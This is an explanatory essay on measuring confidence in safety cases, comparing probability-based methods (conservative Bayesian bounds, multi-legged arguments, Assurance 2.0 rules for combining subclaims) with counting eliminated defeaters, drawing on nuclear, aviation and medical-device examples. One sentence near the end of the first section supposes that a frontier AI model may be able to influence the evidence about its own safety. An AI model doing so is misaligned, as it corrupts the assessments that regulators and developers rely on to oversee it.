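# Probability or eliminated doubts: two ways to measure confidence in a safety case

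## Safety cases and the question of how far to trust them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The people who build or run the system usually write it, and an assessor or regulator reads it before deciding whether the system may operate. Engineers also make such cases for security and other properties, and call them assurance cases. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, compare an assurance case to a case in court, which needs both evidence, such as fingerprints and witnesses, and an attorney's argument for why the jury should take that evidence as a sign of guilt.

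### The parts of a safety case

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, builds a small example around an infusion pump, a device that gives a patient controlled doses of insulin. The conclusion of the case is its top claim, and the statements directly beneath it are subclaims:

- Top claim: the infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use.
  - Subclaim 1: the maker has adequately addressed the risk of hypoglycaemia (too little blood sugar).
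  - Subclaim 2: the maker has adequately addressed the risk of hyperglycaemia (too much blood sugar).
  - Subclaim 3: the maker has adequately addressed the risk of infection.

Hawkins defines the vague terms in the top claim. "Infusion pump" means the device described in one particular design document. "Routine use" means use according to the user's guide. "Adequately safe" means that the maker has reduced the risk of every hazard to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a common British standard that takes cost into account. The subclaims divide further until each rests on evidence. For hypoglycaemia, the evidence might be bench tests of the dose the pump delivers, or an analysis of what the pump does when a part fails.

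Each level of a safety case depends on an inference from the level below, which authors often leave unwritten. For the pump, the inference is roughly that if the maker has dealt with every hazard in the hazard log, the pump is adequately safe. This inference is only as reliable as the log. If nobody thought to list electric shock, all three subclaims can be true even though the pump can electrocute its user.

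*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes the arguments in safety cases as inductive, meaning that the premises strongly support the conclusion but do not prove it. Testers cannot run every path through software of even moderate size, and nobody knows everything about the environment in which a system will work. Safety standards may ask for a case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid", but Rushby found little guidance in them on how to judge whether a case is, and no generally accepted method for grading an inductive argument.

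### Where engineers use them

Safety cases developed in response to disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974. According to Rushby, the British nuclear industry has written safety cases since the 1950s, and legislation made them compulsory for that industry in 1965. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry too. Within a decade of their adoption, reportable offshore accidents in Britain had fallen by more than 75%, though Rushby does not try to separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes in those years.

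Early safety cases were narratives. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design whose safety-critical shutdown system relied on computers, and the engineers on the British safety case found they had no good way to fit computers into it. They began to require an explicit argument explaining how the evidence met the safety goals. Railways, car makers, air traffic services, oil and gas companies and armed forces now also use safety cases, and the US Food and Drug Administration requires them from makers of infusion pumps.

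Safety cases are new to AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers and regulators are considering them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The study starts from an existing template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. The template's top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

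A system can have a safety case that is badly done. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when XV230 was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had missed the key dangers, and he concluded that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft. Somebody had read the safety case and relied on it, which raises the question of how a reader can tell how far to trust one.

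### Risk, and confidence in a claim about risk

Many safety claims already include a probability. A nuclear plant, for example, may have a protection system that must shut the reactor down when something goes wrong. The safety case might claim that the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when called upon, is below one in 1,000. If an engineer adds "and we are 95% sure of that", the 95% is a second probability. It describes how far the engineer's evidence and reasoning justify accepting the claim, rather than how likely the system is to fail.

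Barrett and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster to distinguish a prediction from confidence in it. She predicts that it will be sunny all day tomorrow. In the past, she has been wrong one time in twenty when she forecast sun. If that record is a fair guide to the future, she can say that she expects sun and is 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes her forecasting and the reasons behind it, and it is separate from the forecast even when the forecast is itself a probability ("a 70% chance of sun").

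A developer can also gain confidence in a claim by weakening it. A developer who claims that a system poses no cyber risk at all may struggle to justify much confidence in that claim. The same evidence may better support a claim that the chance of damage above a certain sum stays below a certain percentage. Decision-makers therefore need to know both the level of risk claimed and the confidence in that claim.

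The analogy with weather forecasting is imperfect, because a forecaster can check many earlier forecasts against the weather that followed. Someone writing a safety case for a new kind of system has no such record of similar cases later proved right or wrong, so a figure like 95% has to come from another source. Much of the disagreement over confidence is about what that source could be.

### Uncertainty in the world and uncertainty about the world

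In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) trace the same division to two sources of uncertainty. One of the three recalls discussions thirty years earlier in which software experts refused to attach probabilities to programs at all. They argued that talk of reliability is meaningless because software fails systematically, meaning that a program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time. The reply that eventually became widely accepted is that nobody knows beforehand which inputs will trigger a failure, or when those inputs will occur in use. The three call this "uncertainty-in-the-world", known technically as aleatory uncertainty.

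Suppose an engineer knew that a protection system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) was exactly one in 1,000. She still could not say whether the system would fail on the next demand. Over 1,000 independent demands, it would fail once on average, but there is about a 37% chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) that she would see no failures. Studying the system further would not help her, because she already knows its failure rate exactly.

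In practice, engineers do not know the pfd. They estimate it from tests, analyses of the code and expert judgement, any of which can mislead them. The data may be incomplete, the tests may not resemble real use, or a sound statistical model may not fit the system. Bloomfield and colleagues described this second kind of uncertainty as "uncertainty in the dependability assessment process itself" and thought their field had neglected it. Others call it epistemic uncertainty because it comes from imperfect knowledge. Good evidence can reduce it but rarely eliminates it. Confidence in a safety case concerns this second kind, while a pfd, however small, measures only the first.

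### Two ways to state confidence

One tradition, which includes Bloomfield and Littlewood, measures confidence as a probability. Bloomfield and colleagues use probability in the Bayesian sense, as a person's degree of belief, so they can put test data and expert judgement on one scale. Confidence in a claim is then the probability that the claim is true, and doubt is the remainder, so 95% confidence leaves 5% doubt. In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) consider an assessor who is 95% confident that part of a protection system has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below one in 100,000. The assessor's doubt, one in 20, is 5,000 times the claimed failure probability. They remark that doubts are usually much larger than the claims they attach to, which is a good reason to consider the doubt along with the claim. Writers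 on evidence call this ordinary kind of probability Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician who helped to found probability theory.

The other tradition starts from reasons for doubt. Goodenough and colleagues, at the Software Engineering Institute of Carnegie Mellon University, hold that a claim deserves belief only to the extent that somebody has identified the ways it could fail and ruled them out. They call each specific reason for doubt a defeater, whether it bears on a claim, evidence or an inference. Rushby compares defeaters in an argument to hazards in a system. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein write confidence as i|n, read "i out of n", where n is the number of defeaters identified and i is the number eliminated. This approach is called Baconian, after Francis Bacon, who in 1620 proposed a scientific method that tests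 a hypothesis under varied circumstances instead of collecting instances in its favour. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, disputes that the term originally meant a count of defeaters.

A Pascalian probability of zero means that the claim is impossible, whereas a Baconian 0|n means only that nobody has yet eliminated any of the n doubts about the claim, which may still be true.

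Goodenough and colleagues use a single software test to compare two measures of confidence, probability and the number of doubts eliminated. A program has four blocks of code, each with a one in 1,000 chance of containing an error so gross that any run through the block fails. Before testing, the probability that the program has no such errors is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996. One successful test that runs through three of the blocks raises the probability to 0.999. The Baconian measure, which counts eliminated doubts, rises from 0|4 to 3|4 if only doubts about the blocks themselves are included. Goodenough and colleagues find the Baconian measure more revealing because the probability hardly changes.

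The change looks larger when measured as remaining doubt, which fell from about 0.004 to 0.001. That is a drop of three quarters, and it roughly matches the count of 3|4 because the example gives every block the same chance of error. The two scores differ more at the start. Before anybody had run a test, the probability was already 0.996, based on an assumption about how often programmers make gross mistakes, while the count was zero.

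### What an assessor has to decide

An assessor must approve a pump, refuse it, or send the maker back for more work, and how the safety case expresses confidence affects which of these decisions she can defend. Suppose two makers of similar pumps submit their cases. The first reports 95% confidence that its pump is adequately safe. The second reports that it has eliminated seventeen of twenty defeaters, and lists the remaining three with what it would take to settle each.

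With the first file, she can ask whether a one in 20 chance that the claim is false is tolerable in a device that keeps people alive, and where the 95% came from. Rushby, who is generally sympathetic to probabilistic methods, records the objection that credible probabilities are very hard to find for many items of evidence. With the second file, she knows what further work to demand, but she has no probability to weigh against the harm and cannot be sure that there is no twenty-first defeater. Goodenough and colleagues accept that the list is never complete, and point out that the same is true of any list of hazards.

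Developers and operators also have to decide when they have enough assurance. A British study group on computers in the nuclear industry recommended that, besides making risk as low as reasonably practicable, operators should be as confident as reasonably practicable that their claims are true. This recommendation had not been adopted when Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in 2007. In established industries, a standard can settle much of the question of how much assurance is enough. ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software set out how much rigour a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues note that no such standard exists for frontier AI, so developers have to decide this for themselves. Barrett and colleagues think a probability could help by showing which doubts matter most and when further effort is no longer worthwhile, provided someone can produce one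 that outsiders have reason to believe.

Should an assessor ask for the probability that a safety claim is true, or for a record of the doubts people have raised and removed? Does the answer change for a frontier AI model, since evidence is scarce and the model may be able to influence it?

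## Confidence as the probability that one safety claim is true

A probability that a safety claim is true has to account for everything that could make the claim false. Bloomfield and colleagues name three weak points in any safety case: its assumptions may be untrue, its reasoning may be wrong, and its evidence may be insufficient. Engineers had long dealt with these weaknesses informally. Some standards called for a second, different argument to support the first, but gave no guidance on how much confidence it should add. Bloomfield and colleagues want to express confidence as a number because doubt about a failure rate changes the risk itself.

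### Why the most likely failure rate is too optimistic

The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts only on demand, SIL 2 means an average probability of failure on demand (pfd) between 0.001 and 0.01, and SIL 1 between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose an assessor thinks a system's most likely pfd is 0.003, well within SIL 2. Her uncertainty is lopsided, because the pfd can't be below zero but could be many times higher than 0.003. Bloomfield and colleagues represent her belief with a log-normal distribution, a curve with one peak and a long tail towards high values. They keep the peak at 0.003 and widen the curve to study the effect of her becoming less sure.

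The chance that the system fails on the next demand is the average of all the pfds she thinks possible, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is. The long tail pulls this average above the peak. When her confidence that the system meets SIL 2 is about 67%, the average is 0.01, the border with SIL 1. If she is less confident than that, she should expect SIL 1 performance from a system whose most likely level is SIL 2. IEC 61508 requires 70% confidence in some hardware failure data, which in this example would be just enough to keep the average within SIL 2.

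Safety assessors already often marked a system down a level when they felt unsure about it, and the calculation gives a reason for this. It also explains why checking is worthwhile even when the system stays the same. A test campaign that finds nothing wrong makes the very high pfds less believable, which shortens the tail and lowers the average.

Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 experts to judge a real safety function. The experts gave their opinions four times: after a short presentation, after receiving any extra information they asked for, after seeing what the others had received, and after a discussion. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The rest were about 90% confident that it met SIL 2, yet the pfd implied by their answers was 0.01, again on the border of SIL 2. Twelve people are too few to establish how experts generally behave. The experiment's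 main purpose was to check that a lopsided curve is plausible.

### How many tests a claim needs

Testing is the most direct way to gain confidence in a pfd. A protection system with a pfd of exactly 0.001 gets through n independent demands without a failure with probability 0.999ⁿ. A worse system is less likely to get through. An engineer who wants 99% statistical confidence that the pfd is below 0.001 therefore chooses n so that a system right at the limit would pass at most 1% of the time:

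0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01

n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9

She needs 4,603 demands without a failure. For a pfd below 0.0001 she would need ten times as many.

A statistical confidence of 99% means that an inadequate system has at most a 1% chance of passing the test. This is not quite the same as a 99% probability that the claim is true, because the share of passing systems that are inadequate also depends on how many inadequate systems people submit for testing. To get a probability for the claim, the engineer needs a prior, a statement of what she believed about the pfd before the test. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, point out that if she begins by treating every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely, she reaches a 99% probability after 4,602 failure-free demands, one fewer than the statistical calculation requires. Researchers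 at City University in London, where Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright worked, have used both counts.

Either count takes two things for granted. The test demands must resemble the demands of real use, and the oracle, which is whatever decides whether each response was correct, must never miss a failure. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, a paper they had presented in an earlier version in 2003, work out the cost of doubting such assumptions. Let α be the doubt that remains after the tests if the assumptions hold, and let p be the chance that they do not hold. If the engineer supposes that the claim is false whenever the assumptions are, her total doubt is at most

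α(1 − p) + p

With α and p both at 0.01, the total is 0.0199, so a 1% doubt about the assumptions nearly doubles her doubt about the claim. She can make α as small as she likes by running more tests, but this limit on her doubt will never fall below p.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some claims are far too demanding to establish by testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the example of passenger aircraft in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, a paper on their own method for writing and judging safety cases. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Those aircraft may make a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the rate of catastrophic failure must be no higher than about one per billion hours of flight.

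If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about 50%. A 50% chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or around 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. Reaching 99% statistical confidence in the failure rate would take 4.6 times as long, by the same reasoning that gave 4,603 demands.

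Regulators certify aircraft, and aircraft have a good safety record, so the confidence must come from something other than testing. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers already have grounds, before testing starts, for thinking that the system contains no critical faults. These grounds include how the developers built the software and any mathematical proof that it meets its specification. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an earlier manifesto for the method, uses the term "probability of perfection" for confidence that a system has no faults.

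In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers are 95% confident that there are no critical faults. After n hours of testing without a failure, they can expect another 10 × n hours without a critical failure. This estimate comes from conservative Bayesian inference. The engineers update their beliefs by the usual rules of probability, but where they have not stated a belief, they assume the worst one consistent with what they have stated.

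The system has a 0.95 probability of having no critical faults, in which case it will never fail critically. The engineers assign the other 0.05 to the failure rate that makes the forecast worst. That rate cannot be very high, because the system would probably have failed during the test, or very low, because failure would then be unlikely in the hours that follow. Even with the worst rate, the chance of getting through the next 10 × n hours without a critical failure is about 96%. If the engineers had started by treating all failure rates as equally likely, the chance would have been one in 11.

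Most of that 96% comes from confidence held before the test. People who are 95% sure that a system has no critical faults are already at least 95% sure that it will never fail critically, and the test adds a little over one percentage point. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the 95% is justified.

Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the amount of testing further by noting that the first few aircraft need assurance only for their first few months, for which 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate. As the aircraft fly without critical failures, their flight hours become evidence for the next, longer period.

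### How doubt sets a floor on the risk

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how British regulators decided in the early 1990s whether to license the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The reactor's main protection system relied on software. The safety case at first needed this system to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 0.0001, but the experts could not agree that the evidence for that figure was strong enough. A review then found that 0.001 would be sufficient, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted the new figure, and extensive testing after the reactor was licensed supported it with high confidence.

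People once seem to have reasoned that, because they were fairly confident of a pfd of 0.0001, they could cautiously treat 0.001 as the true value. Nobody had said how confident "fairly confident" was, or how to handle the remaining doubt. In 2007, Bloomfield and colleagues worked out the conditions under which such reasoning is sound, and Bishop and colleagues later extended the result.

Suppose an assessor will say only one thing about a system: her doubt that its pfd is below y is x, so her confidence is 1 − x. Many different beliefs would fit that statement. The most pessimistic of them puts all of her confidence on a pfd of exactly y, the highest value her claim allows. It puts all of her doubt on a pfd of 1, a system that fails every time. The chance of failure on a randomly chosen demand is then

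(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

Whatever else she believes, the probability of failure she assigns cannot be higher than this figure, so she can use it in the safety case for the whole plant and know that it is cautious.

If the plant needs a figure of 0.001 and she can argue for a pfd below 0.0001, then x must be about 0.0009, so she needs 99.91% confidence in her argument. A stronger claim hardly lowers the confidence she needs. Even if she argued that the system could never fail, she would need 99.9%.

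When x and y are both small, their product is negligible and the worst case is roughly x + y. The assessor's doubt adds to the failure probability she claims, so by this method she can never claim a risk smaller than her doubt. Suppose she is 95% confident that a pfd is below one in 100,000. From that alone, she can conclude only that the chance of failure is at most about one in 20. To support a claim of one in 100,000 this way, she would need more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that experts would ever express such confidence, or that others would believe them if they did.

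A more general formula leads to the same place. Let P(ok) be the probability that the argument is sound, R(ok) the risk if it is sound, and R(not ok) the risk if it is not. The overall risk is

R = P(ok) · R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) · R(not ok)

Setting P(ok) to 1 − x, R(ok) to y and R(not ok) to 1 gives x + y − xy again. The result is severe because setting R(not ok) to 1 assumes that the system is certain to fail if the argument is wrong. Engineers might instead be able to show that, even if their argument is wrong, the true pfd is at most 100 times worse than they claimed. For a claim of 0.0001 and a target of 0.001, the confidence they need then drops from 99.91% to about 91%. Bloomfield and colleagues mention such a limit but consider it harder to defend. The engineers would need good evidence about how the system behaves when their main argument is wrong.

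### What failure-free operation adds

Bishop and colleagues concede that the worst case is too pessimistic to be useful in practice when it rests on prior belief alone. It improves quickly once the system has been running, because a single success rules out a system that fails every time. They therefore worked out the most pessimistic belief that remains possible after n demands without a failure.

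The table below uses their figures for an assessor who starts out 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005. Each entry is the highest chance of failure on the next demand that is consistent with her stated beliefs. The columns differ in the probability she gave, before any testing, to the system having no faults.

| Failure-free demands | No stated belief in perfection | 50% belief in perfection | 90% belief in perfection |
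|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010495 | 0.010245 | 0.010045 |
| 10 | 0.000852 | 0.000599 | 0.000398 |
| 50 | 0.000573 | 0.000318 | 0.000118 |
| 100 | 0.000537 | 0.000278 | 0.000080 |
| 1,000 | 0.000504 | 0.000189 | 0.000032 |

After 50 successes, the worst pfd still worth worrying about is roughly 0.02. A system with that pfd would handle 50 demands without failing about 36% of the time, so the test has not ruled it out, but it is much less dangerous than a system that always fails.

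Ten successes bring the first column below 0.001. An assessor who began by treating all pfds as equally likely would need 998 successes to reach a chance of failure of 0.001. Being 99% confident at the start accounts for the difference, but someone must already have justified that confidence by other means.

However long the system runs, the first column never falls below 0.0005. The assessor didn't say how her belief was spread below that figure, so the method always uses the worst case. Bishop and colleagues think most experts would find this too cautious after very many successes. The assessor could also be asked how likely some much smaller pfd is, but people are poor at judging such extreme possibilities. Bishop and colleagues prefer to ask how likely it is that the system has no faults, because an expert can support an answer with reasons, for example that the system's task and design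 are simple or that parts of it have been formally verified. It is much harder to justify believing that a system too complex to be free of faults will almost never fail.

These figures apply to a single demand. An assessor who wants the chance of surviving every demand in a plant's lifetime cannot simply multiply them, because the most pessimistic belief for one question may not be the most pessimistic for another. For the same reason, combining claims about many parts of a system requires separate rules.

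### Adding a second argument leg

If doubt about assumptions limits what one line of evidence can support, engineers can add another line that relies on different assumptions. Each line is called an argument leg. A British defence standard suggested using logical proof for one leg and statistical testing for the other, and the argument for the Sizewell B software also had two legs. The idea resembles a protection system with two channels, in which either channel can shut down the reactor if the other fails.

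Bloomfield and Littlewood estimate how much a second leg adds to confidence. In their example, each leg would give 90% confidence in the claim if its assumptions were certain, and each set of assumptions has a 10% chance of being false. The formula for assumption doubt gives a doubt of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.19 for one leg, or 81% confidence.

With two legs, the engineers' doubt depends on r, the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. If at least one set is true, they still have a valid leg, and their doubt is at most 0.1. If both are false, they suppose that the claim is false. Their overall doubt is therefore at most 0.1 × (1 − r) + r.

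| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false (r) | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (if one is false, so is the other) | 81% |
| 0.05 | 85.5% |
| 0.01 (as if independent) | 89.1% |
| 0 (never both false) | 90% |

A second leg adds nothing if its assumptions fail whenever those of the first leg do. At best, it removes the doubt about assumptions and leaves only doubt about the evidence. Confidence cannot exceed 90% because the calculation cautiously treats two working legs as no better than one. If two working legs made the claim certain, which Bloomfield and Littlewood describe as perhaps unrealistically optimistic, confidence would be 97.2% with independent assumptions.

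Combining legs of different kinds can give higher confidence. A proof that a program meets its specification leaves no statistical doubt, but the specification may fail to capture what the engineers wanted. If there is a 10% chance of that, the proof alone gives 90% confidence. The proof and the testing leg together give 98.1% if their two sets of assumptions are independent.

Bloomfield and Littlewood do not expect the legs to be independent. Engineers who discovered that their tests did not resemble real use would have reason to doubt that they had understood what the system was for, and therefore that their specification was right. The legs can also conflict. A single test failure may be compatible with a claim that the pfd is below 0.001, but it refutes a proof that the program has no faults of that kind. Even a large community of independent checkers can share a blind spot. Bloomfield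 and Littlewood cite research finding that physicists were overconfident for more than a century about how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light, despite continual checking by colleagues and rivals.

Littlewood and Wright examined this dependence with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities directly influence others. Their network has a testing leg and a verification leg, and its variables include the true pfd, whether the specification is correct, and whether the oracle is correct. If the specification is wrong, the oracle may well be wrong too, and both legs can then succeed even if the system is unsafe.

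In one fairly plausible example, testing alone and verification alone each leave a doubt of 0.12 that the pfd is below 0.001. Together they reduce the doubt to 0.045. Assuming independence and multiplying the two doubts would give 0.0144, less than a third of the correct figure.

Another of their examples shows how much confidence can depend on beliefs that test results don't reveal. A system passes verification and 4,602 tests, and there was a 20% chance beforehand that its specification was wrong. If the oracle would certainly have been right even with a wrong specification, the remaining doubt is 0.00022. If the oracle would certainly have been wrong too, the doubt is 0.098, more than 400 times as large, even though the engineers see the same successful results.

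### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which favourable evidence makes a claim less credible. In one, an assessor starts 99.6% confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.001. The system then completes 17,921 tests without failing, and her confidence falls to 66.8%.

The reason is that she expected some failures. On her starting beliefs, a system built to a correct specification would typically have a pfd of about 0.0004, so it should fail about seven times in that many tests. Seeing no failures may mean that the system is better than she thought, but it may also mean that the oracle is missing failures. Her probability that the oracle is wrong therefore rises from 0.6% to 47%. She believes that the specification is more likely to be wrong if the oracle is wrong, so her probability that the specification is wrong also rises,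 from 0.4% to 33%. She also believes that a system built to a wrong specification is likely to be unsafe.

A successful proof can also lower confidence. Littlewood and Wright assume that any system will pass verification against a wrong specification, so a pass can be a sign that the specification is wrong. In one example, a pass lowers confidence from 99.97% to 77%.

Adding a second leg can also lower confidence, even when each leg would raise it on its own. In another example, confidence starts at 80%, and verification alone raises it to 96.6%, while 10,006 successful tests alone raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is 96.7%. An assessor who already had the test results would become less confident on learning that the verification had succeeded, and her doubt would grow almost ninetyfold.

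Littlewood and Wright searched by computer for numbers that would produce these reversals, and admit that some of the numbers do not look like beliefs a real expert would hold. It is an open question whether realistic beliefs could have the same effect. The examples still show that an assessor cannot judge an argument by counting the pieces of evidence in its favour. Littlewood and Wright also take them as a warning about software that calculates belief networks automatically, since a user who saw only the final figure would not know why it had changed.

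The claim that a system never fails avoids part of this problem, because successful tests cannot make it less likely in their model. A perfect system is certain to pass, so the probability that the system is perfect, given that it passed, is the earlier probability divided by the overall chance of passing, which is at most 1. This gives engineers another reason to ask whether a system is perfect, besides the practical one that Bishop and colleagues offer.

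### Whose prior?

All of these probabilities start from a prior, which is somebody's judgement. A sceptic can fairly ask why an assessor chose 95% rather than 80%, and no test of the system will settle the question. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, agree that such figures are subjective and recommend that assessors reach them by consensus where they can. They also acknowledge critics who think that numbers give a false impression of precision. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers were seriously worried about how its O-ring seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. Words can also mislead. In the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure.

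The conservative methods partly answer the sceptic. The assessor supplies one or two figures that she can give reasons for, and the methods assume the worst about everything else. The beliefs she left out therefore cannot make the case look safer than it is, but a mistake in her figures still can.

How much a mistake matters depends on which figure is wrong, and the calculations by Bishop and colleagues can be used to compare the effects. Suppose one assessor is 90% confident that a system's probability of failure on demand is below 0.0005, another is 99% confident, and neither claims that the system might be perfect. Before any testing, their worst-case probabilities of failure are about 0.1 and 0.01. After 1,000 failure-free demands, these fall to 0.00054 and 0.00050, so the disagreement hardly matters.

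A disagreement about perfection, by contrast, grows with testing. Suppose two assessors are both 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.0005, but one also sees a 90% chance that the system has no faults. Before testing, their figures are almost the same. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the assessor who thought perfection likely can claim a pfd of about 0.00003, while the other can claim only about 0.0005. This sixteenfold difference comes entirely from what they believed before testing. A regulator who receives a very small failure probability should therefore examine the evidence for perfection most closely. She should also check the oracle and the choice of test demands, because Bishop and colleagues assume in their calculations that both are beyond doubt.

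## Carrying probabilities up through an argument

An assessor may have a probability for each claim that rests directly on evidence, such as 95% for one backed by tests and 90% for one backed by an analysis of the code. Her decision concerns the claim at the top, so she needs a rule for combining the probabilities at each step of the argument. Depending on the rule, one set of three probabilities can give her a result of 55% or 99.7%.

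### Logic and defeaters before numbers

In Assurance 2.0, the method of Bloomfield and Rushby, this arithmetic comes last. An argument consists of blocks, each with a parent claim, one or more subclaims that support it, and usually a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the step from the subclaims to the parent claim is sound. For the insulin pump, each subclaim would be that the maker has dealt with one of the hazards in the log, and the sideclaim would be that the log is complete.

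The assessor first checks the logic of each block by deciding, yes or no, whether the parent claim must be true if the subclaims and the sideclaim are all true. Rushby had earlier described safety arguments as inductive, but Assurance 2.0 calls for deductive steps wherever possible. If the premises of a step only suggest its conclusion, some condition must be missing. Bloomfield and Rushby want the author to write that condition down, for example in the sideclaim, so that others can see the source of the doubt and challenge it.

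Next she looks for defeaters, and the authors must answer each one or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. They continue until the case is indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change its conclusion. She assigns probabilities only after that.

The order is a response to odd results from other methods. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) suspected that these results arose because the methods used one calculation both to find out whether an argument is sound and to measure how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0 the numbers only have to measure strength. They help engineers decide how much effort they can save on a less dangerous system, compare two arguments, and find where confidence is low.

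At the bottom of the argument, the assessor separates what the evidence is from what it means. Suppose engineers test a program and record which parts of the code ran. They can measure whether "the tests reached the specified coverage", but the useful claim is "the program contains no unreachable code", because a fault could set such code running with unpredictable results. To judge whether the evidence distinguishes between the useful claim being true and being false, Bloomfield and Rushby compare the probability of the measured result in each case. They carry a simpler figure up the argument, the probability that the useful claim is true given the measurement.

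A step with one subclaim needs only multiplication. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident in the coverage claim and 90% confident in the sideclaim, and she assigns a factor of 0.95 to the inference from coverage to the absence of unreachable code. Her confidence in the parent claim is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 68.4%.

### The product and the sum of doubts

For steps with several subclaims, Bloomfield and Rushby at first offered two rules. Both follow from the logical check. The parent claim needs every subclaim, so confidence in the parent is the probability that all the subclaims are true. If they are independent, that is the product of the separate confidences:

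confidence in parent = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

An assessor who cannot assume independence can add up the doubts instead. The chance that at least one subclaim is false is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, so

doubt in parent ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

with a ceiling of 1. The two rules nearly agree when doubts are small. Five subclaims and a sideclaim, all at 99%, give 94% by either.

Both rules give very low confidence in the top claim of a large argument. A block with three subclaims and a sideclaim, all at 99%, gives 96%. If a similar block supports each of those four claims, and the pattern continues until the argument is four levels deep, the argument rests on 256 items. When each of those items has 99% confidence, confidence in the top claim is below 8% by the product rule and zero by the sum of doubts.

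Under either rule, the top figure depends only on the items at the bottom, not on how the argument connects them. Adding an item can only lower the figure. Tests at 95% give 95% by themselves, but tests at 95% and a code analysis at 90% give 85.5%, even if the analysis is a second, independent check of the same thing.

Bloomfield and Rushby completed a replacement in December 2025 and released it as a preprint in March 2026. They no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use. They argue that a claim can have several subclaims for different reasons. Some sets cover different hazards, while others check one thing in two ways. The logical check can treat them all alike, but a probability has to reflect why the author included each one.

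### Four relations between subclaims

The new method starts from all the scenarios that are consistent with what people know and in which the parent claim would be false. Bloomfield and Rushby call each scenario a concern. They draw the concerns as small circles scattered over a rectangle, and each subclaim as a coloured shape covering the concerns it removes. Confidence in the parent claim is the area the shapes cover together, so the assessor has to know how they overlap.

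Diverse subclaims remove overlapping sets of concerns by different means. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the assessor is 95% confident that testing rules out unreachable code. She is 90% confident that static analysis, which examines the code without running it, does the same. If the two fail independently, a concern survives only by escaping both, so she multiplies the doubts:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

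Her confidence is 99.5%. Independence is a strong assumption, and it matters most when confidence is low. Two subclaims at 49% each give 74% by this rule. The true figure could be as low as 49%, if they remove the same concerns, or as high as 98%, if they remove entirely different ones. Littlewood and Wright's example of a testing leg and a verification leg also showed the danger of assuming independence.

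Partitioned subclaims each deal with a separate region of the rectangle, such as one hazard, one component or one set of operating conditions. The assessor weights each region by its share of the total risk and takes the weighted average. Suppose 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second hazard alone, and 10% from everything else, including both hazards at once. Her confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%:

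0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905

One subclaim may also remove only concerns that another already removes. It then adds nothing, and confidence in the parent is the larger of the two figures. Bloomfield and Rushby see no reason to write such an argument on purpose, but they keep the rule as a cautious fallback for an assessor who cannot show that her diverse subclaims are independent. For testing and static analysis, the rule gives 95%.

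Cumulative subclaims build on one another in sequence. For example, Barrett and colleagues' claim that a developer would withdraw a dangerous AI function in time requires the developer to detect an attack, then revise the safety case, then take the system offline. The assessor multiplies the probability of the first subclaim by the probability of the second given the first, and then by that of the third given both. This is the product rule with conditional probabilities, and here it gives the exact probability that all three subclaims hold.

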